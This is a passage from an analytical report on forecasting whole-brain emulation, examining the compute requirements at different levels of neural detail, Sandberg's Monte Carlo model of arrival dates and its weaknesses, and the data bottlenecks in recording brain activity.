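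The date depends more on the machine's speed than on the number of operations, because a project pays for the whole machine. At Fugaku's efficiency, a whole brain would need 10 to 50 times the roadmap's figure, which would delay the electrophysiology dates by 6 to 10 years in the fast case and 14 to 22 in the slow case. Better software might recover some of the lost efficiency. Low efficiency is not unique to Fugaku, though. Feng and colleagues' simulation, a spiking model of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, reached 1.1% of the combined peak of the LineShine nodes it ran on (2.4 × 10^16 of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPS). They don't report how long a period of brain activity the run covered, so its slowdown is unknown.

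### What could lower the requirement

Modelling each neuron with fewer compartments would save the most computation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in many situations two to five compartments are thought to be enough to capture how a neuron's dendrites (its branching inputs) interact with its cell body. Using that few would cut the roadmap's computing estimate for the electrophysiology level by a factor of more than 1,000, which would move the projected date about 20 to 45 years earlier.

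Simpler neuron equations save less computation than they seem to. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Izhikevich's simplified neuron can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, instead of the usual 13, when a program runs it accurately with short time steps. At 40 operations per millisecond, the top of the range for the simplest spiking neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons takes 3.4 × 10^15 FLOPS. That is less than a tenth of what the synapses take if the program updates them only when spikes arrive, so simplifying the neurons further would save little.

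Updating synapses only when spikes arrive also reduces the computation needed for detailed models, even when their neurons need continuous updates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cuts the total by several orders of magnitude for their five-compartment model. The reduction is smaller in densely connected networks with high firing rates, where the program has to manage a very large number of events at once.

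A learned approximation would replace a neuron's equations with an artificial neural network trained to give the same outputs. The roadmap's estimate of 10^22 FLOPS, divided among 86 billion neurons that are each updated a thousand times a second, allows about 10^8 operations per neuron per update. At two operations per weight, each neuron's network could have nearly 60 million weights without needing more computation than the equations.

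Such a network would also suit AI chips, because neurons of the same type could share one set of weights and so use the chips' efficient matrix arithmetic, which a spiking simulation does not use. Nobody has shown that this approach works for a whole brain, and the simulation would still have to send spikes between neurons.

But learned models need a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that highly predictive models of the worm *C. elegans* learned purely from recordings would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. Approximating one neuron at a time would be easier, because a detailed simulation of that neuron could supply the training examples. The result would emulate the brain at the level of whole neurons, but not what happens inside them. If a memory depends on the state of a particular dendrite, the network would have to represent that state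 too.

### What could raise the requirement

Wang and Aimone, in their 2024 commentary on the Fudan University simulation, plot the estimated computation needed to simulate one second of brain activity. Their curves scale the model up to a whole human brain, then add random synaptic behaviour, learning and anatomically realistic dendrites. The scale runs from 10^9 to 10^27 FLOPS, and its top is a billion times the speed of an exascale machine. They expect the additions to push the requirement far beyond conventional supercomputers but say they can only speculate about how far, so the chart is a guide to which kinds of detail are computationally demanding rather than a measurement.

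Randomness in synapses, one of the three additions, need not take much computation. Each synapse releases its chemical signal with some probability, so the simulation needs a random number whenever a spike arrives. At five spikes a second, 10^15 synapses need 5 × 10^15 random numbers a second. Even at a hundred operations each, that is 5 × 10^17 operations a second. Feng and colleagues estimate that their random-number generator could in theory reach 1.7 × 10^18 on LineShine. A program that drew a number for every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step would need 2,000 times as many random numbers.

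The computation needed to simulate learning depends on the learning rule. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2007 run on an IBM BlueGene/L with 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, which changed each synapse's strength according to the timing of spikes. It ran ten times slower than real time on 4,096 processors, each with a peak of 2.8 gigaflops. Scaling this to 10^15 synapses in real time gives a peak speed of about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, less than modern GPU runs without learning suggest. The run used time steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than usual, and its processors were slow relative to their memory, so it used more of their peak speed. A simple learning rule evidently doesn't have to increase the computation by factors of ten. Rules that follow the calcium in every synapse continuously would need more computation.

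Learning also raises the memory requirement. The BlueGene run had about 21 bytes of memory per synapse, compared with eight in the roadmap. Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% of the original by regenerating synapses from a formula, which works only if the synapses never change. They left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The estimates differ most on dendrites, from five compartments per neuron in the 2025 report to 10,000 in the roadmap. On the 2025 report's assumptions, the neurons would start to need more compute than the synapses at about 100 compartments per neuron, when the neurons alone would need 10^19 FLOPS. The Fugaku model exceeds that level, with hundreds of compartments per neuron.

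By the roadmap's count, chemistry adds the most computation, because the metabolome level tracks 10^18 quantities and updates each one 10,000 times a second. Many chemical signals change much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals, have lasting effects because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them quickly. If a program could update the chemicals ten times a second on average, the requirement would fall from 10^25 FLOPS to 10^22, the same as for electrophysiology. Calcium near an open channel changes within milliseconds and would still need short time steps, so the true saving would be smaller.

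Slower updates would not reduce the memory requirement of a million terabytes, though. With a budget of $1 million, memory would then set the date for the metabolome level, unless processing progress is slow. Enough memory would become affordable between 2075 and 2102, and enough processing, in the best case, between 2066 and 2116.

A project might also need to run its emulation faster than real time. Wang and Aimone point out that spikes take milliseconds and learning takes seconds, while the growth of new neurons and the rewiring of synapses can take months. They want much faster simulations so that researchers can study conditions that develop over weeks or months. Checking a month of an emulation's learning in one day would require running it at thirty times real time, which at a fixed budget means waiting another 9 to 19 years.

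## How is doubt about the required detail turned into a probability distribution over dates?

Nobody knows which level of detail an emulation needs, and the choice between the spiking and metabolome levels changes the projected hardware date by decades. A forecaster can give each level a probability, work out a date for each, and report the spread. Sandberg did this in 2014 with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every uncertain quantity at random, calculates a date from the draws, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that give a date before a given year is the estimated probability of emulation by that year.

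### One run of the model

Each of the 100,000 runs follows the same steps:

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred near the electrophysiology level (level 5), with a spread of one level.
2. Convert the level into a computing requirement, C, using the roadmap's counts of neurons, compartments or molecules.
3. Draw a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion.
4. Draw a hardware curve, M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. The program picks points at random from a historical price record, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the record contains. It then fits an S-shaped curve to them, which climbs steeply and later levels off.
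5. Find the year in which M(t) × B = C. This is the hardware date. If the curve levels off too low, there isn't one.
6. Draw the year in which serious research on scanning and scan interpretation starts, within 30 years. Add a scanning time with a mean and a standard deviation of ten years, and a neuroscience time with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

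Suppose a run draws level 5, which needs 10^22 FLOPS, and a budget of $10 million. Each dollar must then buy 10^15 FLOPS. If scanning succeeds in 2037, neuroscience succeeds in 2051, and the curve reaches 10^15 FLOPS per dollar in 2058, the run records an arrival in 2058, the latest of the three dates. If the curve instead levels off at 10^14 FLOPS per dollar, the run never produces an emulation.

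The ten-year figure for scanning comes from a comparison with the human genome effort. Sandberg calls neuroscience the hardest part to estimate. He also assumes that a scan can somehow be turned into a working model, because he sees no way to estimate the chance that it can't. All his probabilities are therefore conditional on emulation being possible in principle.

### The three versions

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the paper used the price series from Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001). Version 1.2 switched to data from Koh and Magee (2006), moved the older results to an appendix, and added a test with a pure exponential in place of the S-curve.

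| Hardware curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Before 2040 | Runs that never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 2.4% | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 10% | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | – | none |

The medians in the first two rows leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. With the Koh and Magee data, 80% of runs succeed and half of those arrive before 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2072, if arrivals are spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile. With the Nordhaus data, the chance is about 25% by 2059 and 37% by 2074, and it never reaches 50%, because only 49% of runs ever succeed. The Nordhaus version has the earliest median but also the lowest chance that emulation ever happens.

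Readers easily overlook that condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives "approximately 50 percent probability of WBE by 2064" without mentioning the runs that fail, and it attributes the figure to the 2008 roadmap, whose tables list hardware dates without probabilities.

### Why a curve with no ceiling gives later dates

The exponential's median date is 51 years later because its constant growth rate has to fit the whole historical record, including the slow decades. An exponential does, however, eventually reach any requirement.

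Computing improved faster after 1940 than before. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) estimates that computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, with faster growth since. That is a tenfold gain every 13 years before 1940 and every 7 years from 1940 to 1980. Nordhaus found growth of over 30% a year across the century but 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's series improved tenfold about every four years in the 1980s and 1990s.

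An S-curve can follow the steep recent part of such a record and flatten later, often after it has passed the requirement, while an exponential averages the steep part with the slow one. The roadmap's 2007 figure of 2.33 MFLOPS per dollar can be used to estimate how much this changes the date. With a budget of $32 million, the median of the model's range, the electrophysiology level needs price-performance to improve by 8.1 orders of magnitude. That would take 43 years at 55% annual growth, until 2050, or 71 years at 30%, until 2078.

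The averaged line also starts too low, because a straight line fitted to a record that bends upward runs below the data at the end. At 30% annual growth, each factor of ten in that shortfall delays the projected date by 8.8 years.

Sandberg considered fitting separate exponentials to separate periods, so that the forecast would extend the recent rate. He objected that a forecaster can get nearly any rate of progress by placing the break near the end of the data. The objection is reasonable, but fitting a single exponential from 1900 onwards is also a choice, and it gives data from mechanical calculators as much weight as data from microchips in projecting the 2050s.

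Newer data would help settle the rate. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. The Koh and Magee data end before that slowdown, just after a burst of progress around 2000, so an S-curve fitted to them probably climbs too fast in the 2010s and 2020s. Sandberg recommended updating the calibration with newer processor data.

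### Hanson's objection to the cost floor

Robin Hanson read an early version based on Nordhaus's data and liked the approach, but he objected to the S-curve. Because the curve levels off, the cost of computing soon reaches a permanent floor, by about 2040 in the median curve. If an emulation is still too expensive by then, it always will be, and growing a brain in a womb will always be cheaper than computing one. Hanson could accept physical limits and a slower fall in cost, but he found it implausible that the cost would stop falling soon and stay far above that of biological brains, which themselves seem far from optimal.

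One answer is that the model compares a brain with a detailed simulation of one, and running real proteins may well stay cheaper than simulating them. That makes a permanent gap more believable at fine levels of detail, but it doesn't explain why progress should stop within a few decades.

In version 1.2, Sandberg accepts much of the criticism. He says it is pessimistic to assume that physical limits imply a minimum economic cost per operation, and grants that a sufficiently rich civilisation might afford vast amounts of computing. He uses the exponential version to test what happens without that minimum. He also warns against treating the 20% of runs in which emulation never arrives as a serious bound on its probability.

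Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a physical minimum known as the Landauer limit. On the rough assumption that each floating-point operation erases a hundred bits, an emulation at the metabolome level, with 10^25 FLOPS, would draw at least 2.9 megawatts, a fifteenth of what the LineShine supercomputer draws today. An emulation that locates every protein complex, with 10^30 FLOPS, would draw at least 290 gigawatts, the output of a few hundred large power stations. So this limit would not stop a government from emulating a brain at levels 4 to 6, and reversible computing, which erases almost nothing, could in principle get below it.

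Hanson's objection therefore holds for the levels of detail that get most of the probability. Nothing in physics requires the price of a FLOPS to stop falling before those levels become affordable. The share of failed runs, 20% or 51%, mostly reflects how a curve-fitting program extrapolates from data that end around 2000.

### Where the spread comes from

The distribution is so wide because moving one level up or down from electrophysiology changes the requirement by three or four powers of ten, or 3.5 on average. The model's standard deviation of one level is therefore about 3.5 powers of ten.

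The base-10 logarithm of the budget is uniformly distributed over a range of width 3, so its standard deviation is 3/√12, or about 0.87.

The requirement and the budget enter the formula as a ratio, so their logarithms subtract, and for independent draws the squares of the standard deviations add:

√(3.5² + 0.87²) = 3.6 powers of ten

If price-performance grows tenfold every five years, the standard deviation of the projected date is 18 years. It would be 17.5 years if the budget were known, and 4.3 years if the required level of detail were known. Doubt about the level of detail accounts for 94% of the variance (the squared standard deviation).

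The middle half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 years spans 24 years, compared with 27 years in the model's main version, so the calculation explains most of the width. Uncertainty about hardware growth, scanning and neuroscience also affects the width, but these effects can't simply be added because the model takes the latest of three dates, which changes the shape of the distribution.

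The spread of dates is proportional to the time a tenfold gain takes, so the slower growth of recent years widens it. The standard deviation is 21 years if a tenfold gain takes 5.8 years, the full rate for AI chips, and 47 years if it takes 13 years, the slower rate that seems likely for spiking models.

### The same draws at today's prices

The table below applies the model's distribution over levels to 2026 hardware. The arithmetic is original to this report and covers only the hardware date. It assumes the distribution is centred exactly on level 5, rounds each draw to a whole level, and fixes the budget at $32 million. As in the earlier tables, the price covers an H100 and its share of the server and network.

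| Level drawn | Share of draws | Hardware date, tenfold every 5.8 years | Hardware date, tenfold every 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or coarser | 7% | already affordable | already affordable |
| 4, spiking | 24% | 2035 | 2044 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 38% | 2058 | 2096 |
| 6, metabolome | 24% | 2075 | 2135 |
| 7 or finer | 7% | 2081 or later | 2148 or later |

In both columns, the chance that a project of this size can afford the hardware by 2050 is about 30%. Nearly all of that probability comes from draws in which spiking neurons or something coarser is enough. The median date is 2058 at the faster rate and 2096 at the slower one. At seven years per tenfold gain, a more likely rate for electrophysiology, the median is 2064. Sandberg's median arrival date is also 2064, but this is a coincidence because his figure includes scanning and neuroscience as well.

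The table uses the roadmap's printed requirement of 10^18 FLOPS for the spiking level. Measured simulations suggest 10^20 FLOPS, which would move the spiking date to 2046 at the faster rate and 2070 at the slower one. At the slower rate, the chance by 2050 would fall from about 30% to 7%.

### Levels are not evenly spaced

The model draws a level number as if the levels were evenly spaced, but the numbers only give their order. In the roadmap's printed totals, the requirement rises by three orders of magnitude from level 3 to 4, four from 4 to 5, three from 5 to 6, one each from 6 to 7 and 7 to 8, and thirteen in the last step, from 9 to 10.

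A symmetric bell curve over levels of detail therefore becomes lopsided when converted to FLOPS. A draw two levels coarser than electrophysiology lowers the requirement by seven powers of ten, while a draw two levels finer raises it by only four. Using these uneven steps instead of a uniform 3.5 powers of ten per level reduces the standard deviation of the requirement to 3.2 powers of ten.

The projected date also depends on the centre of the distribution, which Sandberg describes only as somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side. Moving it half a level towards the metabolome adds about 1.5 powers of ten to the computing requirement, which makes the projected date seven to eight years later if hardware improves tenfold every five years.

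A distribution over FLOPS would avoid the problem, but someone would still have to say how likely each figure is.

### The workshop poll

The probabilities in the model rest on an informal poll at the May 2007 workshop. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the consensus "appeared to be level 4‐6". They mention two dissenters who favoured coarser models and two who pointed to levels 8 and 9, but they don't say how many people answered or what each person chose. Several of the thirteen participants named in the roadmap's acknowledgements worked on nanotechnology, philosophy or economics rather than on the brain.

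Participants also interpreted the question differently. John Fiala, whose scheme of levels the roadmap adapted, thought that an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain. To capture the full contribution of ion channels, chemical messengers and random synaptic transmission, he thought it probably needs the complexity of level 6 or finer. Others thought that capturing an individual brain's properties takes at least level 5. The two who mentioned levels 8 and 9 expected a mature emulation to run mostly at levels 4 and 5, once people understood the basics. A forecast of the first emulation should therefore allow for more detail than a forecast of the cheapest one.

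The bell curve fits the middle of the poll well, with 87% of draws on levels 4 to 6, but it fits the edges badly. Only 0.6% of draws reach level 8 or finer, although two of perhaps thirteen people (15%) took those levels seriously.

The table shows how much the choice of distribution matters. The second row uses the roadmap's actual steps. The third is based on an assumed thirteen voters, with the two optimists on level 3, the two pessimists on levels 8 and 9, and the other nine divided evenly among levels 4 to 6. The last row spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOPS, the range that Zanichelli and colleagues quote from the roadmap. All rows include the doubt about the budget.

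| Distribution over the requirement | Spread at 5 years per tenfold gain | At 5.8 years | At 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, even steps of 3.5 powers of ten | 18 years | 21 years | 47 years |
| Bell curve, roadmap's steps | 16 years | 19 years | 43 years |
| Head count of the workshop | 23 years | 26 years | 59 years |
| Even from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOPS | 22 years | 26 years | 57 years |

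All four distributions centre on a requirement between 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22 FLOPS, so they differ mainly in width. The one based on a head count is about 40% wider than the bell curve.

### The hardware curves

The fitted curves diverge widely by 2100. In the main version, the median computing power that year is 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar, with a 90% interval from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46, a difference of more than a factor of 10^37.

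The top of that interval, 3 × 10^52 operations per second per dollar, is physically absurd. Sandberg cites a limit of 10^40 operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores its bits in single atoms, so one dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of such computers. He justifies the S-shape by physical limits, but the program derives each curve's ceiling only from past prices. A remedy would be to ask experts how far computing can go and draw the ceilings from their answers.

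The absurdly high curves have a limited effect on the dates, because they pass every plausible requirement early and the arrival date then depends on scanning or neuroscience. The low curves matter more, because they produce the runs in which emulation never arrives.

There may also be an error in units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level (level 7). The roadmap puts level 7 at 10^26 FLOPS, but 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions a second, more than level 9 needs. The description may simply be wrong. Or the program may have compared requirements in FLOPS with prices in MIPS without dividing by a million. That would make every hardware date too late by the time six tenfold improvements take, or 30 years if each takes five years.

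The published figures aren't enough to determine the share of runs in which emulation never arrives. A rough reconstruction can estimate it by assuming whole-number levels of detail centred on 5, the median budget, and a bell curve for the logarithm of computing power on each side of its 2100 median.

| Share of runs that never arrive | Correct units | Units confused | Sandberg's result |
|---|---|---|---|
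| Koh and Magee data | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| Nordhaus data | 39% | 77% | 51% |

The first row suggests a mistake, while the second suggests there is none. The error may have entered with the new data in version 1.2, but nobody can confirm that without the program. Unit errors are a known risk with these records. For example, AI Impacts warns that the axis of a chart by Nordhaus appears to be mislabelled by about seven orders of magnitude.

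### Draws that should depend on each other

The scanning and neuroscience dates share a starting year, but the model otherwise treats its draws as independent. The level of detail affects only the computing requirement, although it should also affect the scanning and neuroscience dates.

A finer level of detail needs a finer scan, so the scanning date should move later as the level gets finer. The neuroscience date should move earlier, because Sandberg and Bostrom explain that coarser models demand radically more understanding. Basic mechanics is well understood, while the computational functions of whole brain areas are probably very complicated. A run that draws a coarse level gets an early hardware date and should tend to get a late neuroscience date, but the model doesn't link the two. Linking them would remove some of the earliest arrivals.

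Sandberg names other links that his model leaves out. Good scans would probably speed up neuroscience, which would in turn improve the scans. He also models energy efficiency separately from price, although hardware that becomes very cheap has probably become very efficient as well.

The model omits the cost of electricity and storage. In his energy simulation, many curves pass the Landauer limit after 2050, which would require reversible operations. Storage matters most for runs that combine the spiking level with a small budget, because $1 million is now projected to buy enough memory at about the same time as enough arithmetic. Including either cost could only delay a run's date or leave it unchanged.

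### Later surveys and estimates

None of the later surveys or estimates examined here gives probabilities for the roadmap's levels. Several come close enough to test the workshop's consensus.

*What are memories made of?* asked 312 neuroscientists how detailed a brain scan would have to be for someone to read a memory from it. The options ran from the quantum states of molecules up to structures about 500 nanometres across. A majority dismissed the atomic details of molecules, but a majority also thought the scan would have to record the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some instances. That corresponds to about levels 7 to 9 of the roadmap, which is finer than the workshop's consensus.

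The answers can't replace the poll directly, because they are about measurement rather than simulation. A scanner might have to record a receptor molecule to find out how strong a synapse is, but the program could then store that strength as one number. Still, the answers make the 0.6% that the bell curve gives to levels 8 and finer look low.

Asked for the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories, survey respondents split into one group around 75% and another around 10%. A distribution with two peaks may describe this kind of doubt better than a single bell curve centred between those values. The response rate was 12% among memory specialists and 7% among other neuroscientists, so the sizes of the two groups are uncertain.

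People who preserve bodies in the hope of future revival are more confident about emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 of them, who on average gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be able to revive someone preserved by 2025. The team acknowledges that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. They argue that the disagreement over the required detail, which nobody can yet resolve, affects how soon emulation will come but probably not whether it will. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists scanning and computing power among the reasons for doubt and concludes that emulations may never arrive.

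Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power would match the brain's abilities. Matching those abilities is an easier target than emulation, so using such an estimate as a distribution for C would make the dates too early.

### Evidence that would narrow the distribution

The most useful experiment would test whether spiking models are enough, because that question divides the probability most evenly. In the whole-level version of the bell curve, 31% of draws fall on level 4 or coarser and 69% on level 5 or finer.

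| Result of the test | Spread of hardware dates at 5 years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| No test | 16 years |
| Spiking models or coarser ones are enough | 7 years |
| Spiking models are not enough | 9 years |

Either result would roughly halve the spread, but ruling out everything finer than the metabolome level would remove only 7% of the draws and barely change the spread.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a way to test how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers would build a "gold standard" model of a small piece of tissue at the highest possible resolution, then simplify it step by step and check when its behaviour starts to differ. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also propose using functional tests to decide which details a model can leave out. The method requires the detailed model to be correct, and researchers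 can establish that only by comparing it with living tissue.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with the help of an AI model, argues that researchers could settle the choice between simple neuron models and models with several compartments in small animals whose wiring is fully mapped. It estimates that the models with several compartments need about a hundred times as much computing, whereas the roadmap's electrophysiology level needs ten thousand times as much as its spiking level. If that were the only choice left and computing per dollar rose tenfold every five years, the doubt about detail would shift the date by ten years.

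Researchers have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* for nearly four decades without producing a faithful emulation of the worm, which suggests that the test is harder than it sounds. Part of the problem is that a wiring diagram doesn't record how strong the connections are or how the cells respond. A University of Warwick article on digital copies of the brain describes a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which grades a model by how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the brain it represents. A very detailed simulation with guessed parameters ranks low on such a scale.

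The length of the test also matters. The memo distinguishes the rules by which neurons fire, which work within milliseconds and which researchers know fairly well, from the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. The slower rules depend on molecular machinery, as shown by the effects of common drugs and lost sleep on memory. A spiking model could therefore seem sufficient in an experiment lasting a few seconds but fail to learn as the animal does over a week.

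## Is hardware the last requirement to be met?

The date when hardware becomes sufficient is the date of the first emulation only if scanning and neuroscience are ready by then, and in 2026 both are behind. Computers have been fast enough to run a simple model of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, yet nobody has emulated one. For a human brain, hardware probably won't be the last requirement met if modeling spiking neurons is enough and someone will spend a billion dollars or more. If an emulation has to model electrophysiology or finer detail, hardware could still be the last.

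### Which requirement came last in the 2014 model

In each run of his Monte Carlo model, Sandberg noted whether hardware, scanning or neuroscience arrived last. He published the share of runs in which each came last, for both of his price records. The last two columns below give these shares recalculated to include the runs in which emulation never arrives.

| Outcome | Koh and Magee data, runs that arrive | Nordhaus data, runs that arrive | Koh and Magee data, all runs | Nordhaus data, all runs |
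|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | 45% | 16% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | 28% | 25% |
| Hardware never good enough | – | – | 20% | 51% |

Hardware is usually the last requirement met with the Koh and Magee data, while neuroscience is usually last with the Nordhaus data. The published shares must leave out the failed runs, because hardware's share with the Nordhaus data is only 32%, yet 51% of runs fail for lack of hardware. If the failed runs are included, the two versions nearly agree, with hardware as the obstacle in 65% of all runs with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data.

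The answer reverses between the two data sets because their price curves end at very different levels. The median run needs about 3 × 10^8 million operations per second per dollar (10^22 FLOPS on a budget of $32 million). With the Nordhaus data, the median curve has levelled off at 6.4 × 10^8 million by 2100, barely twice that, so in a large share of the demanding runs the hardware never becomes affordable, and those runs are not counted. In most of the remaining runs, the hardware is available early and neuroscience is the last requirement met. With the Koh and Magee data, the median curve ends about a trillion times higher, so the demanding runs do finish, but late, and they count as hardware-limited.

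Sandberg says the shares depend heavily on the model. A rough reconstruction of the failure rate in his main version suggests that he may have confused FLOPS with MIPS. If so, its hardware dates are too late and the 56% is too high.

The shares depend just as much on Sandberg's guesses about the other two requirements. He gives scanning about a decade and neuroscience a spread of 30 years, both counted from a random start within 30 years of 2014. He flips negative scanning times to positive. If he treated neuroscience the same way, and every starting year is equally likely, half of the runs have enough neuroscience by about 2050.

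These guesses can be set against the 2026 hardware prices used earlier, with the same $32 million budget. The table is original arithmetic.

| Level of detail | Hardware date, fast and slow price trend | Chance that neuroscience comes later than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking, from measured runs | 2046, 2070 | 59%, 19% |
| Electrophysiology | 2058, 2096 | 35%, 3% |
| Metabolome | 2075, 2135 | 14%, under 1% |

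On his assumptions, hardware is the last requirement to be met more often than not, except at the spiking level with the fast price trend. A bigger budget makes hardware less likely to be last. With $1 billion, the fast-trend hardware date for measured spiking models is 2037, and the neuroscience requirement is met later than that in about three-quarters of runs.

The neuroscience column is the least reliable. Sandberg thought there was probably no way to estimate progress on interpreting scans, because researchers learn which past projects it resembles only after they have made most of the progress. His starting window is also 12 years old. He defined the start as a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains, and no such effort exists yet for humans. Removing the runs that started before 2026 would move the neuroscience dates later.

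### Overshoot

If the hardware requirement is met first, hardware keeps getting cheaper until the other requirements are met. Sandberg measures the result as overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars could run when emulation first becomes possible.

Suppose a project with budget B can afford the hardware, but w more years pass before the neuroscience is ready. If price-performance grows tenfold every D years:

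overshoot = ($1 million / B) × 10^(w/D)

If hardware is the last requirement met, w is zero and the overshoot ranges from 0.001 for a billion-dollar project to 1 for a million-dollar one. The first emulation then runs on a single expensive machine, and copies become affordable slowly. If neuroscience is last, thousands of copies could immediately follow the first working emulation. A project could also use the spare computing power to run a few emulations very fast, until the brain model can't be split among more processors. Sandberg expects a dramatic economic shift if many emulations are possible from the start.

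In Sandberg's main version, the most tightly clustered half of the runs have overshoots below 1,000. A quarter reach several billion, and a tenth reach 10^16. The most extreme cases occur when the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of falling hardware prices. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible these cases are. The extremes are smaller with the Nordhaus data, because the curves level off lower, and overshoots are generally mild with a pure exponential.

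There are good reasons to discount the extremes. They rely on the same fitted curves that reach physically impossible speeds by 2100. They would also take a long time to reach at today's growth rates. A project with a $32 million budget would wait 26 years for an overshoot of 1,000 at the full AI chip trend, and 59 years at the slower rate that seems likely for spiking models. An overshoot of a billion would take 61 and 137 years, respectively.

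The model also leaves out memory, whose price has been falling more slowly than the price of AI chips. Each additional emulation needs its own memory, so cheap processors alone aren't enough to run many copies. The next table adds the price of ordinary DRAM to the price of processors, using the fast and slow trends from the earlier sections. It assumes that the first emulation arrives in either 2064, Sandberg's median date, or 2125, the median date in a survey of neuroscientists described below.

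| Level of detail | Emulations per $1 million in 2064, fast and slow trend | Emulations per $1 million in 2125, fast and slow trend |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking, from measured runs | 14, 0.01 | 500,000, 430 |
| Electrophysiology | 0.4, 0.0001 | 400,000, 5 |

Prices are unlikely to fall steadily for a century. Even if they did, the fast case would give hundreds of thousands of emulations, not billions, because memory would account for nearly all the cost by then. For 2064, the overshoot is small or absent. The lowest figure, 0.0001, means that one emulation would still cost about $9 billion, so the hardware requirement would probably still be unmet.

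Spare hardware may not make an emulation much faster. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates a top speed of about five times real time with current links between chips. The model has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish before the next step begins. At a hundred times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic but not the time a message takes. Spare hardware would therefore make it easier to run many copies than to run very fast ones.

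### The shortage of data

In the online summary of their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms." Emulations have parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron takes to recover after firing, that researchers can set only by measuring real brains. In the full report, they describe existing models as severely data-constrained. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and they often lack the molecular labels that would show how each connection behaves.

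The worm is the best evidence for this view. Schons notes that one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm has 302. By the roadmap's count of 10^11 FLOPS per neuron at the electrophysiology level, the whole worm needs 3 × 10^13 FLOPS, less than half the 32-bit speed of one H100. At the metabolome level it would need about 450 H100s, which would cost $20 million with servers and networking. No one has emulated the worm, even though the hardware is affordable at all three levels the roadmap takes seriously.

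Researchers have not recorded all of a worm's neurons while it moves freely. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons of an immobilised worm for a few minutes, and less than a third when it crawls freely. The worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can track.

The fruit fly is in a similar position. A gaming graphics card can run a simple model of its 140,000 neurons, so at the RTX 4090's launch price a million dollars would buy enough hardware for about 600 such models, but there is no full fly emulation to run on it. A 2024 model by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced feeding and grooming responses using the fly's complete wiring diagram, but most of the virtual brain was silenced to keep it from interfering.

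Sandberg suggested a way to tell which requirement is holding the field back. If hardware is the obstacle, emulations of small animals should already work, and only scale should be missing. If neuroscience is the obstacle, the field may seem to make no progress for a long time and then succeed suddenly. Emulations of small animals do not work yet, which suggests that neuroscience is the obstacle.

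The general formula for a hardware date can also give a rough date for recording. Optical microscopes can now read about a million neurons 20 times a second each, or 2 × 10^7 readings a second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 1.4 × 10^10 readings a second and a human brain 1.7 × 10^13. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or tenfold every 14 years. Their full report gives a faster recent rate, with recording capacity up a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every 8.5 years.

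| Target | Shortfall today | Date at 8.5 years per tenfold gain | Date at 14 years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mouse brain | 700-fold | 2050 | 2066 |
| Whole human brain | 860,000-fold | 2076 | about 2110 |

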